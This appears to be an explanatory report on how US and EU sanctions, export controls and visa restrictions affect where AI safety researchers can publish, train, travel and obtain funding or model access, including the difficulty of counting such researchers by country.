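# How sanctions and export controls reshape the global distribution of AI safety researchers

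## How can sanctions and export controls reach a researcher?

Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named people, organisations or whole countries, which governments impose for foreign-policy reasons. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments designed both with weapons, money and trade in mind, but they also affect which scientists may receive a grant, publish in a foreign journal, visit a laboratory, take a job or use a computing cluster. These scientists include AI safety researchers, whose main work is technical or policy research to prevent serious harm from AI systems. They are a small group, and no dataset tracks their movement across borders, so most of the evidence on how sanctions shape where they work comes from science in general, above all in Iran, Cuba, Russia and China.

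Sanctions and export controls have no separate category for AI safety research, so a paper on detecting deception in a language model is subject to the same legal tests as a paper on antenna design. Most of those tests come from US law, partly because US sanctions are unusually broad and partly because many of the field's publishers, conferences, funders and AI companies fall under US jurisdiction.

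### The legal instruments

A comprehensive embargo covers nearly all dealings with a country. The United States has embargoes on Cuba, under regulations from 1963, and on Iran, where President Clinton imposed comprehensive trade sanctions in 1995. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, gives the history of both in *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2004). Embargoes affect researchers because they forbid trade in services as well as goods. Editing a manuscript, teaching a course or running a conference can each count as a service to someone in Iran.

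The embargo binds US persons: citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone on US soil, and organisations set up under US law. An author in Tehran breaks no US law by submitting a paper, but the American editor who handles it might. The editor can avoid that risk by not answering. American funding can also bring non-Americans under the restrictions. The *OFAC Guidelines* (2026) of the Wenner-Gren Foundation, a US funder of anthropology, require a Treasury licence, or a letter stating that none is necessary, before a non-American at a non-American institution can receive a grant for work in Iran, unless an existing general permission covers the project. For work in Russia, which is under heavy sanctions but no comprehensive embargo, a written promise not to pay sanctioned parties or ship controlled goods is normally enough.

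The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list) identifies by name the parties with whom US persons may not deal and whose property they must freeze. The ban extends to any company that listed parties own by 50% or more. The law firm Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* contrasts this rule with the practice for the Commerce Department's lists. Country matters less here. Americans may not deal with a listed company whether it is in Shenzhen or Moscow, but they may deal with an unlisted company in the same city.

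The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export-control rules. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, say that US companies may deal with listed entities, though people often mistake the list for a blacklist like the SDN list. The FAQs warn that every such transaction is a "red flag" that calls for extra checks. Wire transfers and purchases are not forbidden in themselves, and hiring a former employee of a listed university is lawful. The licence requirement applies to the item whoever sends it, so it binds a distributor in Singapore as well as one in Texas, and BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Legally separate subsidiaries of a listed organisation fall outside the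 requirement for now. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover majority-owned affiliates but then suspended it, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Export controls also apply within the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An employer in California may therefore need a licence to share controlled technology with an Iranian engineer, even if the technology never leaves the country. According to BIS, employees of a listed university are subject to the same licence requirements as the university, but its students are not, because they owe it no fiduciary duty.

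Research-security lists are newer and milder. They name foreign institutions and affect eligibility for research funding, but do not themselves ban contact. Under Canada's list of Named Research Organizations, published in 2024, the federal granting agencies will not fund a project in a sensitive field, including AI, if a researcher on the grant is currently affiliated with a listed institution or receives funding from it. The US Defense Department keeps a comparable list, which its programme managers consult when they review proposals for basic research. These lists bind applicants and funders, and the usual penalty is losing the grant.

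Penalties under the other instruments are on a different scale. Under the emergency-powers law behind the Iran embargo and most SDN listings, the civil maximum is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under the older law behind the Cuba embargo, it is $111,308. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation* (2025) gives both amounts, which still apply because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, 2026). Wilful violation of the Iran rules carries up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Export-control offences carry the same criminal maximum, and BIS's *Penalties* also lists a civil maximum of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, plus the possible loss of all export privileges. The Treasury does not have to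 prove intent to collect a civil penalty. Even a tiny chance of a penalty is discouraging for a publisher considering one article that might bring in a few thousand dollars.

### What the law leaves open to science

The Berman Amendment of 1988 denies the President authority to use sanctions to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", in any format and whether commercial or not. Publications are the first item on its list of examples, so on a plain reading it protects journals. The Treasury's regulations interpret the exemption more narrowly. They cover only works "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place, and exclude substantive alterations or enhancements. Work on an unfinished book therefore counts as a service and is not exempt. Scientific papers change between submission and printing, so the Treasury's exemption does not fully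 cover the process of publishing them.

IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004) recounts how this gap became a public dispute. In the summer of 2001, a bank flagged a transaction between an Iranian institution and the IEEE, a large engineering society headquartered in the United States. The IEEE asked the Treasury whether the embargo applied to it and decided to comply while it waited for a ruling. On 30 September 2003, the Treasury ruled that editing, including "correction of syntax, grammar" and the reordering of sentences, was a prohibited service that required a licence. Berman called this position "patently absurd" in a letter to the agency. More than 5,000 IEEE members signed a petition against the society's own restrictions, which most affected its 1,700 members in Iran.

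The Treasury partly conceded on 2 April 2004. Its letter to the society (OFAC, 2004) allows reviewers to point out errors, ask for more data, correct the mathematics and recommend acceptance or rejection, because the author remains free to ignore their advice. Copy-editing is exempt too, including labelling units and sizing illustrations. The exemption ends where a reviewer's work replaces the author's. A "collaborative interaction" that results in co-authorship "or the equivalent thereof" remained a prohibited export of services, so in effect an American could point out errors in an Iranian colleague's proof but could not help write a new one.

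The American Historical Association reported that Treasury officials described the letter as guidance for publishers in general. But PEN America objected in *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* that the letter gave no assurance to publishers whose methods differed from the IEEE's, and that nothing in the statute supported the distinction between finished and unfinished work. The second objection seems stronger, because Congress wrote the exemption broadly. The Treasury never conceded it. In December 2004 it instead issued general licences, standing permissions that anyone may use without applying, for publishing with authors in Cuba, Sudan and Iran.

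The Iranian version is still in force, and eCFR's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing* has the text as of June 2026. It permits the collaboration on manuscripts and the substantive editing that the April letter had refused, and it covers advance payments, royalties and marketing. The Government of Iran may not be a party, but academic and research institutions and their staff do not count as government, so a professor at a state university qualifies and an official in a ministry's technology office does not. The authorization excludes services for the development, production or design of software, and probably also work with people whom a study observes or interviews. According to a commentary on *OFAC IA-2013-302015-1*, a Treasury licence for one academic project in Iran, the agency distinguishes collaboration with editors and co-authors from work with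 research subjects. On that reasoning, a safety study that paid Iranians to rate a chatbot's answers would need its own licence.

A licence is also a weaker protection than a statute, because the agency that grants it can withdraw it. On 24 August 2026, OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) indefinitely suspended five licences, including permissions for academic exchanges and certain educational services, conference-related services, and some teaching in third countries. It allowed fifteen days to wind down these activities. It did not suspend the publishing licence, but the Treasury announced further changes to its Iran licences on 8 and 10 September, so a publisher relying on a text from the summer should check it again.

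Export controls have broader exclusions than sanctions do. eCFR's *Published* excludes technology and software that are available to the public without restriction. It also excludes a manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to co-authors, editors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public on acceptance. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results of fundamental research, defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions.

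The exclusion covers a project's results but not necessarily its inputs. If a company gives a university team controlled software for a study, that transfer can need a licence even though the resulting paper does not. A result can also become subject to control again once the researchers or their employer decide to keep it confidential. Academic safety research fits the exclusion easily because it mostly ends up on public servers. Safety work inside an AI company often doesn't qualify, since it uses unreleased models and the company may hold back the results.

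The European Union relies mainly on lists and sector-specific bans. EU law forbids making funds or economic resources available to people and organisations on its sanctions lists, and it binds EU nationals everywhere, EU-registered companies and anyone on EU territory. The EU has no embargo on Cuba, and a 1996 regulation forbids European companies to obey the American embargo. In September 2025 the EU restored the nuclear-related sanctions on Iran that it had lifted after the 2015 agreement. Since 2022 it has barred Russian bodies that are more than half publicly owned, including most universities, from EU and national public funding programmes, with some exceptions. Its 2021 export-control regulation exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research, much as the American rules do. Member states set the penalties, but a 2024 directive requires a maximum prison term of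 at least five years for the most serious sanctions offences.

### Why a researcher becomes isolated

The law is only one reason why a scientist in Iran or Russia might lose contact with colleagues abroad, but sometimes it is clearly the cause. For example, an American could lawfully host an Iranian speaker at a workshop without a specific licence in July 2026, but needed one in October.

Over-compliance means refusing dealings that the law allows, out of caution or to cut costs. The IEEE episode is an unusually clear example, because publishers in one country faced the same rules and behaved differently. The American Institute of Physics and the American Association for the Advancement of Science refused to follow the Treasury's reading of the rules. Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers* reports that a few other publishers adopted restrictions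 like the IEEE's while most carried on as before. Whether an Iranian physicist could publish in America in 2003 thus depended a good deal on the journal. Over-compliance still happens. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, pointed its authors to a range of sanctions that it admits, in *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), was far broader than it had to apply. A milder form of over-compliance is delay. Berkeley Lab's *Export control considerations for entities on BIS Entity List* sets out a review for visitors, guest lectures and collaborations that involve listed organisations, although the law permits most of these activities. The review is prudent for a national laboratory, but it gives a host choosing between two equally good candidates a reason to invite the one who doesn't need it.

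A voluntary boycott is a refusal on moral or political grounds that the law does not require. Many Western universities cut their ties with Russian institutions in 2022 for such reasons. Publishers and firms may also withdraw from a country because business there has become unprofitable, payments fail or staying would do too much damage to their reputation. It can be hard to tell from outside why an organisation has withdrawn. *No English Test for You* (Ziabari, 2026) reports that English-language testing in Iran stopped on 1 September 2026, after the latest US sanctions. Without a test score, many applications to foreign universities cannot go ahead. The timing points to the August suspension, but testing would have stopped in the same way whether a US testing company had lost its licence, a non-US company could no longer move money or a company simply wanted to avoid trouble.

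A researcher's own government can also isolate them by refusing permission to travel, screening manuscripts, cutting internet access or treating foreign contacts as suspect. Host countries can keep researchers out under immigration law, whether or not sanctions apply. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, had never attended NeurIPS and told The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) that the difficulty of getting a US visa was part of the reason.

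Many studies count something before and after sanctions, such as joint papers or emigrating scientists, and attribute the difference to the sanctions. Suppose joint papers between two countries fall by 40% in the two years after a new round of measures. The law may have forbidden the collaborations, university lawyers may have discouraged them, scholars may have refused them in protest, or the sanctioned government may have stopped its scientists from travelling. All of these tend to begin within weeks of one another because the same war or crisis sets them off, and that crisis usually damages the economy and the research budget too. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all these causes.

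Policymakers need to distinguish these causes because each has a different remedy. A new exemption helps where the law is the obstacle, while clearer guidance or a promise not to prosecute helps with over-compliance. Neither addresses a boycott or a government's refusal to let its researchers leave. To separate the causes, a study needs to compare cases where one varies and the others stay constant, such as listed and unlisted universities in the same country, or publishers that responded differently to the same rule.

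Accounts from inside the affected countries rarely include such a comparison. Alinia-Ahandani (2026), in *Open Access Realities Under Sanctions*, attributes Iran's fall from 15th to 17th place in a world ranking of scientific output to the combined effect of sanctions, economic restrictions and limits on publishing by Iranian scholars. Iran's indexed output did drop, from over 78,000 documents in 2022 to about 74,000 in 2023. But the US embargo was by then 28 years old, so its existence alone cannot explain a one-year change, and a country's rank also depends on how fast other countries' output grows. The account is good evidence that Iranian researchers face these barriers, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed to the decline.

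### One paper, three authors

Three hypothetical researchers each submit the same paper to a US journal. The paper describes a method for monitoring language models and includes code. The first researcher is in Tehran and has no employer. The second works for a company on the SDN list, in a country that is not under a comprehensive embargo. The third is a professor at a Chinese university on the Entity List. None of them is personally on any list.

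| What the publisher wants to do | Unaffiliated author in Tehran | Employee of an SDN-listed firm | Professor at an Entity-Listed university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, copy-edit and publish | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Rewrite substantially or co-write | Lawful under the publishing licence | Licence needed if the work is for the firm | Lawful |
| Pay royalties | Lawful under the publishing licence | Not to the firm without a licence | Lawful |
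| Send controlled software or technology not meant for publication | Licence needed | Licence likely to be needed | Licence needed where the listing covers the item |

The author in Tehran faces the harshest rules of the three but has the clearest answer, because the Treasury has dealt with almost exactly this case. Peer review and copy-editing fall under the statutory exemption, and the publishing licence covers the rest. The code could still cause a problem. Printing it alongside the paper looks like ordinary publishing, but an editor who helped to develop it further would be providing a software service, which the licence excludes. Most AI research appears at conferences, but since August 2026 organisers have had no general permission to provide conference services to someone in Iran, so the author would do better with a journal.

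A paper by an employee of an SDN-listed firm is the hard case. The Berman Amendment limits the President's powers over information, whoever the author is, and OFAC closed its 2004 letter by extending its conclusion to papers from "an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited". That is good authority for reviewing and printing the paper. But OFAC was answering one society's questions about four country embargoes, and the later publishing licence lifts only the prohibitions in the Iranian regulations, not a listing under another programme. Giving the firm anything of value, or accepting a fee from it, risks being a dealing with a blocked party. The risk depends largely on whether the employee writes privately or on the firm's behalf, and an affiliation line under the title suggests the latter. A cautious publisher will decline the paper, and it is hard to say whether that is compliance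 or over-compliance.

The publisher can do everything that publishing involves with the professor. The Entity List restricts the supply of controlled items, and a manuscript being prepared for publication is not a controlled item. BIS states that companies may even run joint research projects with listed universities, as long as the work remains fundamental research. The publisher should still check that the university is not on the SDN list, since some organisations are on both lists. Legal problems would arise if the American side sent the professor proprietary code for testing. Under a rule that BIS (2026) announced in November, they would also arise if it gave the university remote access to advanced chips.

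## Where do AI safety researchers work, and how are they counted?

Measuring how these rules affect where AI safety researchers work requires knowing where they work now, but the available counts disagree widely. China has about 4% of the field in one count and 12% in another. The results depend largely on whether people or papers are counted, and on how safety research is defined.

### People and papers

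The best-known headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates how many full-time equivalents each devotes to it. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number. The estimates total 604 technical researchers at 67 active organisations, plus about 500 people at 49 organisations that do policy, governance or advocacy. In 2022 he had put the whole field at 400.

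McAleese's count of AI safety researchers is probably too low. One reader noticed that his figures for past years had risen since the 2022 edition, as if he were still finding people who had been in the field all along, and suggested that the true current total might be 50–100% higher. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a simpler model, in which each organisation has its present staff in every year since its founding. This inflates the early counts, giving Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, so the model's 21% annual growth rate for technical staff is probably too low as well.

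Safety staff at the large AI companies are especially hard to count. McAleese lists 25 people at OpenAI, 15 technical and 10 in governance. Olson (2026) estimated in a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, gives the figure as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. The two OpenAI figures are about six months apart and differ eightfold, which is more likely to reflect a different definition than rapid hiring. The field has certainly grown too. Fellowships that train newcomers expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field, though many of them will not stay.

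Papers are easier to count than researchers, and they list their authors' institutions. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in a very large collection of publications. For 2019–2024, it counts 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation, or 12%. Germany, the United Kingdom and India follow with between 2,300 and 2,600 each. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%.

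A third measure is the share of conference papers that are about safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to assign each of 69,290 papers to a single class based on its title and abstract. Ten conferences had accepted these papers between 2020 and 2025. The model classed 2,182 of them as safety papers, and their share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. A similar classification of 55,794 papers at three of those conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) yields 2,328 safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, before this year's NeurIPS. In 2025 it was 6.1%, close to Silva's figure despite the different definitions and venues.

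These conference counts are good evidence of growth, but they give little information about where researchers work, and they leave out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. Conference rules can also distort the counts. If a conference turned away authors from listed institutions (those named on a sanctions, export-control or research-security list), its count would fall even if those authors kept working as before.

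### How the definition changes the map

ETO counts roughly 56,000 articles for 2019–2024, about 25 times Silva's total. ETO covers far more journals and conferences, but it also uses "a very broad definition" meant to capture "everything in the ballpark", according to its *Still a drop in the bucket*. The prominent research clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. Silva's safety class includes only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Silva puts fairness under ethics and the robustness of narrower models in a separate class.

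The effect is visible in ETO's ranking of companies, where the German engineering firm Robert Bosch is in the top ten with 93 articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. In McAleese's headcount, Anthropic has the second-largest technical team. The two rankings can both be right. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website, which a collection of scholarly articles may not include. Bosch makes car parts, so it has good reason to study the reliability of image recognition.

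Far fewer Chinese papers count as AI safety research under a narrow definition. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of these papers. The monthly figure amounts to about 180 papers a year, while ETO's data shows an average of more than 1,100. The 2024 figure is now old, and Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. But growth since 2024 can't explain the gap, because ETO's data also ends in that year.

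Counting only fairness research changes the order of countries. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, collected 692 papers on bias in AI. American institutions contributed to 389 of them, British ones to 79 and Chinese ones to 60. China's share of author contributions was 19.1% in work on language models but 1.5% in general fairness research. China therefore looks like a major contributor to AI safety if the field is defined as making language models behave, but a very minor one if it is defined mainly as preventing discrimination.

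| Count | What it covers | Total | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Full-time equivalents at safety organisations, 2025 | about 1,100 | not given | about 4% |
| ETO, all articles | English-language articles, broad definition, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% |
| ETO, top-cited | The most-cited tenth of those articles | about 5,500 | 30% | 16% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Papers on bias and fairness | 692 | 56% | 9% |

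The Chinese share in the first row comes from adding up the Chinese entries on McAleese's list. In the other rows, a paper with authors in two countries counts toward both countries' totals.

Even figures from a single source can be hard to compare over time. In ETO's three editions, the American share of safety articles falls from 40% (2017–2022) to 30% (2018–2023) and then 21% (2019–2024), while China's stays at 12%. The American decline is at least partly an artefact. Thirty per cent of the 45,000 articles in the second edition is about 13,500, but the third edition counts only 11,829 American articles. The count should have risen, because American output was growing and the third edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a year with more articles. ETO must have changed its data or its classification between the two editions, so a study that used these shares to date the effect of an export-control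 rule would produce seriously misleading results.

### Who the counts miss

McAleese's list includes one technical group in China, which has ten people at Peking University, and four Chinese policy organisations with 35 people in total. It has no entries in Russia, Iran or Cuba. Yet Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have the second- and third-highest numbers of safety articles in ETO's data, and Tsinghua has more top-cited safety articles than any other institution.

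The headcount covers organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. These are common in California and London, where philanthropists have paid for dozens of small specialist institutes. Elsewhere the same research usually takes place in a computer science department or a state laboratory with a broader mission, so the headcount can miss it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the example of Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institution whose stated focus is not safety but which runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform that includes safety tests. The headcount also uses LinkedIn staff profiles, which are a poor guide in Russia and China because Russia has blocked the site since 2016 and LinkedIn closed its Chinese app in 2023.

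Counts based on organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety miss many researchers in the West too. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, only about 600 have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The proportion is falling, and in 2026 it was about 150 out of 954. If most published safety papers come from outside the recognised safety community, the people who write them are easy to overlook everywhere, especially in countries where that community has no institutions.

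Article counts include anyone who publishes, but they reveal little about the most heavily sanctioned countries. Russia, Iran and Cuba are all outside ETO's top ten, where Japan is last with 931 articles, so the ranking shows only that each has no more than 931. ETO's *Documentation* also warns that some articles carry no information about their authors' institutions, and that the data exclude unpublished military and commercial research, as well as anything without an English title or abstract. The language limit affects China most, and ETO advises particular caution with its figures for China. If sanctions pushed Russian or Iranian authors towards domestic journals, some of their work would also drop out of the data even though the research continued.

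ETO assigns an article to the country of the author's institution, whatever the author's origin, which is its most serious limitation for a study of migration. If an Iranian researcher moves from Tehran to Toronto, their articles count for Iran before the move and for Canada afterward. Brain drain, a lasting net loss of skilled people through emigration, would therefore appear as falling output in one country and rising output in another. The same pattern would appear if Iranians stopped publishing and Canadians published more. Telling the two apart requires tracking individual authors as their affiliations change.

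### From science in general to AI safety

Researchers have followed individuals in this way for AI as a whole. In *talent in talent out*, interface draws on the movements of more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals and notes a decrease in Chinese-trained AI talent in workforces around the world. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* concluded in September 2026 that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent. Decades of publication data exist for science in general, including from countries under embargo. Any claim about AI safety researchers has to be inferred from these larger groups, first from science in general to AI research, and then from AI research to AI safety.

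Evidence from other sciences is a fairly strong guide to how sanctions affect AI research when they restrict people and institutions. A visa refusal, a frozen bank transfer or a cautious university lawyer affects a computer scientist much as it affects a chemist. The evidence is a weaker guide when sanctions restrict goods. A chemistry laboratory may stop work because it can't import a reagent or spare part, but much of what a machine-learning group needs is free online, including most new papers and a good deal of code. Evidence from the laboratory sciences may therefore exaggerate the damage to AI research. However, American export controls specifically target advanced chips, and a group that cannot get them may be worse off than the average for science would suggest. AI researchers may also leave sooner than their colleagues in other departments because foreign companies pay well for their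 skills.

A country's strength in AI research is a poor guide to its strength in AI safety research, as the figures for China show. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the five institutions that produced the most AI articles between 2017 and 2022 were all Chinese. In safety research, two of the top ten institutions are Chinese, and an American university ranks first. Sanctions may therefore affect a country's AI research and its safety research differently.

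One difficulty is that the field is small. Safety makes up about 2% of AI research by ETO's broad definition, so a country that published 1,000 AI articles a year would publish 20 on safety, perhaps from three or four groups. That total could halve if one professor left or double with one new grant. Averages from large populations of scientists are a poor guide to numbers this small, and a before-and-after comparison would mostly reflect chance.

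Safety research also differs from AI research as a whole in how much it depends on access to models. Some safety research needs only mathematics or a small model on an ordinary computer, and sanctions do little to stop it. Research on how the most capable systems behave needs those systems, and the companies that own them decide who may use them and how closely outsiders may inspect their internals. General AI researchers can often do useful work without such access, so evidence from AI research as a whole is likely to understate the obstacles to this part of safety research. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reduce this difference but do not remove it.

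Money probably matters more than either. Many governments and companies fund AI research in general, including in countries under sanctions, but independent safety research relies heavily on a few funders and employers in the United States and Britain. The safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS credit Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, 120 times, and the next private foundation or fund 10 times. The largest technical teams in McAleese's count include the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI models, with 31. A safety researcher cut off from these institutions and the fellowships they recruit from, whether by US law or an employer's caution, has far fewer alternatives abroad than a specialist in computer vision.

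The resources available to researchers at home differ greatly between countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed public evidence on 24 countries and found that nearly half had relatively stable arrangements for safety research and risk modelling. According to the report, progress is uneven because this work depends on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. These are a large part of a country's safety capacity, meaning the people, funding, computing power and institutions it has for making AI safe. China has large universities, its own AI companies and a growing number of safety groups, so a Chinese researcher who loses American contacts can often continue working. Scientists in Iran and Cuba have had far fewer resources at home, so evidence from those countries is a better guide to other small, isolated research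 systems than to China.

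## Which parts of AI safety work are closed to people in sanctioned countries?

Someone living in Iran, Cuba or Russia faces a barrier at most stages of a career in AI safety. People often enter the field through a training programme that pays a stipend, usually in Berkeley or London. They then need models and computing power, and later a grant or a job. US law creates some of the barriers, and companies and charities choose to impose others. Stipend terms and model access mostly depend on where a person lives, but the US entry ban depends on nationality. An Iranian who moves to Toronto can collect a stipend and use the models there, but still can't get a US visa to train in Berkeley.

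### Training and stipends

CAIS, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, does not pay stipends to people who live in China, India, Russia, Somalia, Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Syria, North Korea or any other country where US sanctions forbid it to send money. Residents of these countries may still take part in its programme unpaid. The rule depends on residence rather than nationality, so a Russian living in Canada could still receive a stipend.

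The list is much longer than the law requires. The United States has no sanctions programme against India, and no US rule forbids paying an ordinary student in China. India's own restrictions on foreign donations might explain its inclusion, but CAIS gives no reason. Russia is under no comprehensive embargo, and the Wenner-Gren Foundation can normally fund work there. The law may not require Cuba's inclusion either. In 2016 the Treasury added a general permission for grants, scholarships and awards to the Cuba regulations, and while that permission stands it may well cover a course stipend. The embargo on Iran does forbid such a payment without a licence.

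Iranians may no longer be able to take up the offer of an unpaid place, because live teaching is a service and the Treasury's August suspension covered certain educational services. Joining even a free discussion group led by an American might require a licence. A student in Tehran can still read a finished textbook or watch a recorded lecture, because both are informational materials.

The larger fellowships publish no such list of countries and exclude people mainly through their rules on location and visas. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, will pay $1,600 a week for twelve weeks from January 2027, plus travel and housing. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, non-US citizens may apply and can get exchange-visitor (J-1) visas to come to Berkeley. Fellows who have trouble getting a US visa can probably work from the London office, but MATS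 offers no visa support there. It decides on remote participation case by case, depending mainly on the mentor.

Anthropic has a stricter rule. Its fellows for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, with permission to work there, and the company did not sponsor visas. This excludes everyone living in Iran, Russia or Cuba, but also everyone living in Germany, so sanctions are not the reason. The consequences are still serious, because the fellowship pays $3,850 a week and more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from Anthropic.

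Even programmes that allow remote work, which look more promising, may exclude people in sanctioned countries. OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Fellowship to remote participants and left eligibility details to the application form. But fellows receive credits for OpenAI's models instead of access to its internal systems, and OpenAI does not support those models in Iran, Cuba or Russia. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, accepts remote fellows from many countries, with exceptions that it does not name. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* also requires fellows to spend the first two weeks in Washington. IAPS provides invitation letters, but fellows must get the visa themselves. In exceptional circumstances, it can let fellows start late and miss some or all of the Washington programme, but it does not say whether a visa refusal would count.

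### Entering the United States or Britain

The United States has restricted entry for Iranians and Cubans since June 2025, and a second proclamation has continued the restrictions since 1 January 2026. Thomas Jefferson University's *Department's Guide to Visa Sponsorship* lists Iran under the full ban, which covers immigrants and all temporary visitors. The partial ban on Cuba covers tourists and short-term business visitors (B visas), students (F and M) and exchange visitors (J). Cubans therefore cannot get either the visa that MATS sponsors or a business visa for the two weeks in Washington.

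The exceptions are narrow. According to NAFSA's *Proclamation December 16, 2025 Travel Ban Effective January 1, 2026*, the ban applies only to people who were outside the United States without a valid visa on 1 January 2026, and it exempts permanent residents, refugees and dual nationals who travel on another country's passport. The Secretary of State can also make individual exceptions, but the *FAQ* from NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, calls this an "extremely high-bar waiver", so an applicant for a three-month fellowship can't count on one.

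The partial ban still lets Cubans apply for some skilled-work visas, including the H-1B, the usual visa for specialist employees. A Cuban can therefore in principle enter for a research job, but not for the fellowship that usually leads to one. However, Visa Lawyer Blog's *Presidential Proclamation Expands Travel Ban Effective January 1, 2026* reports that many of the affected nationalities now receive visas valid for at most three months and a single entry.

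In August 2026 a federal court struck down a separate pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries, including Iran and Russia. The travel ban remained in effect, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*, updated on 1 September. Fonseca (2026), in *US Visa Curbs on Cubans Remain in Force*, confirmed in November that Cubans still faced a suspension of tourist, student and immigrant visas. Morales (2026), in *U.S. Embassy in Havana*, reported that the embassy does process immigrant visa applications, but the restrictions severely limit how many visas it can issue.

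Russia is on neither the full nor the partial list, so a Russian can lawfully apply for a J-1 visa, but there are practical obstacles. In September 2025 the State Department directed Russians to apply for temporary visas in Astana or Warsaw, so the interview requires a trip abroad. The European Commission ended multiple-entry Schengen visas for most Russians in November 2025, so they must submit a new application for each workshop in Europe.

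These rules are immigration law, so a Treasury licence to pay or teach an Iranian doesn't exempt anyone from them. They effectively bar most Iranians and Cubans, wherever they live, from in-person programmes in Berkeley such as Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, which pays $8,400 a month for five months. The US ban doesn't apply in London, but MATS and Anthropic both leave fellows to get their own permission to be there.

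### Models, code and computing power

Much safety research consists of sending a model thousands of test prompts through its API, the interface that lets a program use the model directly. OpenAI and Google don't offer their APIs in Iran, Cuba, Russia or China, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* doesn't list those countries either. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it may block accounts used from unsupported countries and will block users who pay with a method from one. A Russian who has moved to Armenia, which OpenAI supports, could therefore still lose access by paying with a Russian bank card.

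US law cannot fully explain these lists, because all three companies are subject to it and their lists differ. In versions dated between April and mid-2026, OpenAI supported Afghanistan and Sudan, Google supported Sudan and Venezuela, and Anthropic supported none of the three. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes its limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". It argues that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data, and that those companies could use Claude's outputs to train competing models. Anthropic therefore also excludes companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions. This argument concerns companies under state control. It applies less well to an academic who wants to test whether a model lies, though a supplier may struggle to tell the two apart.

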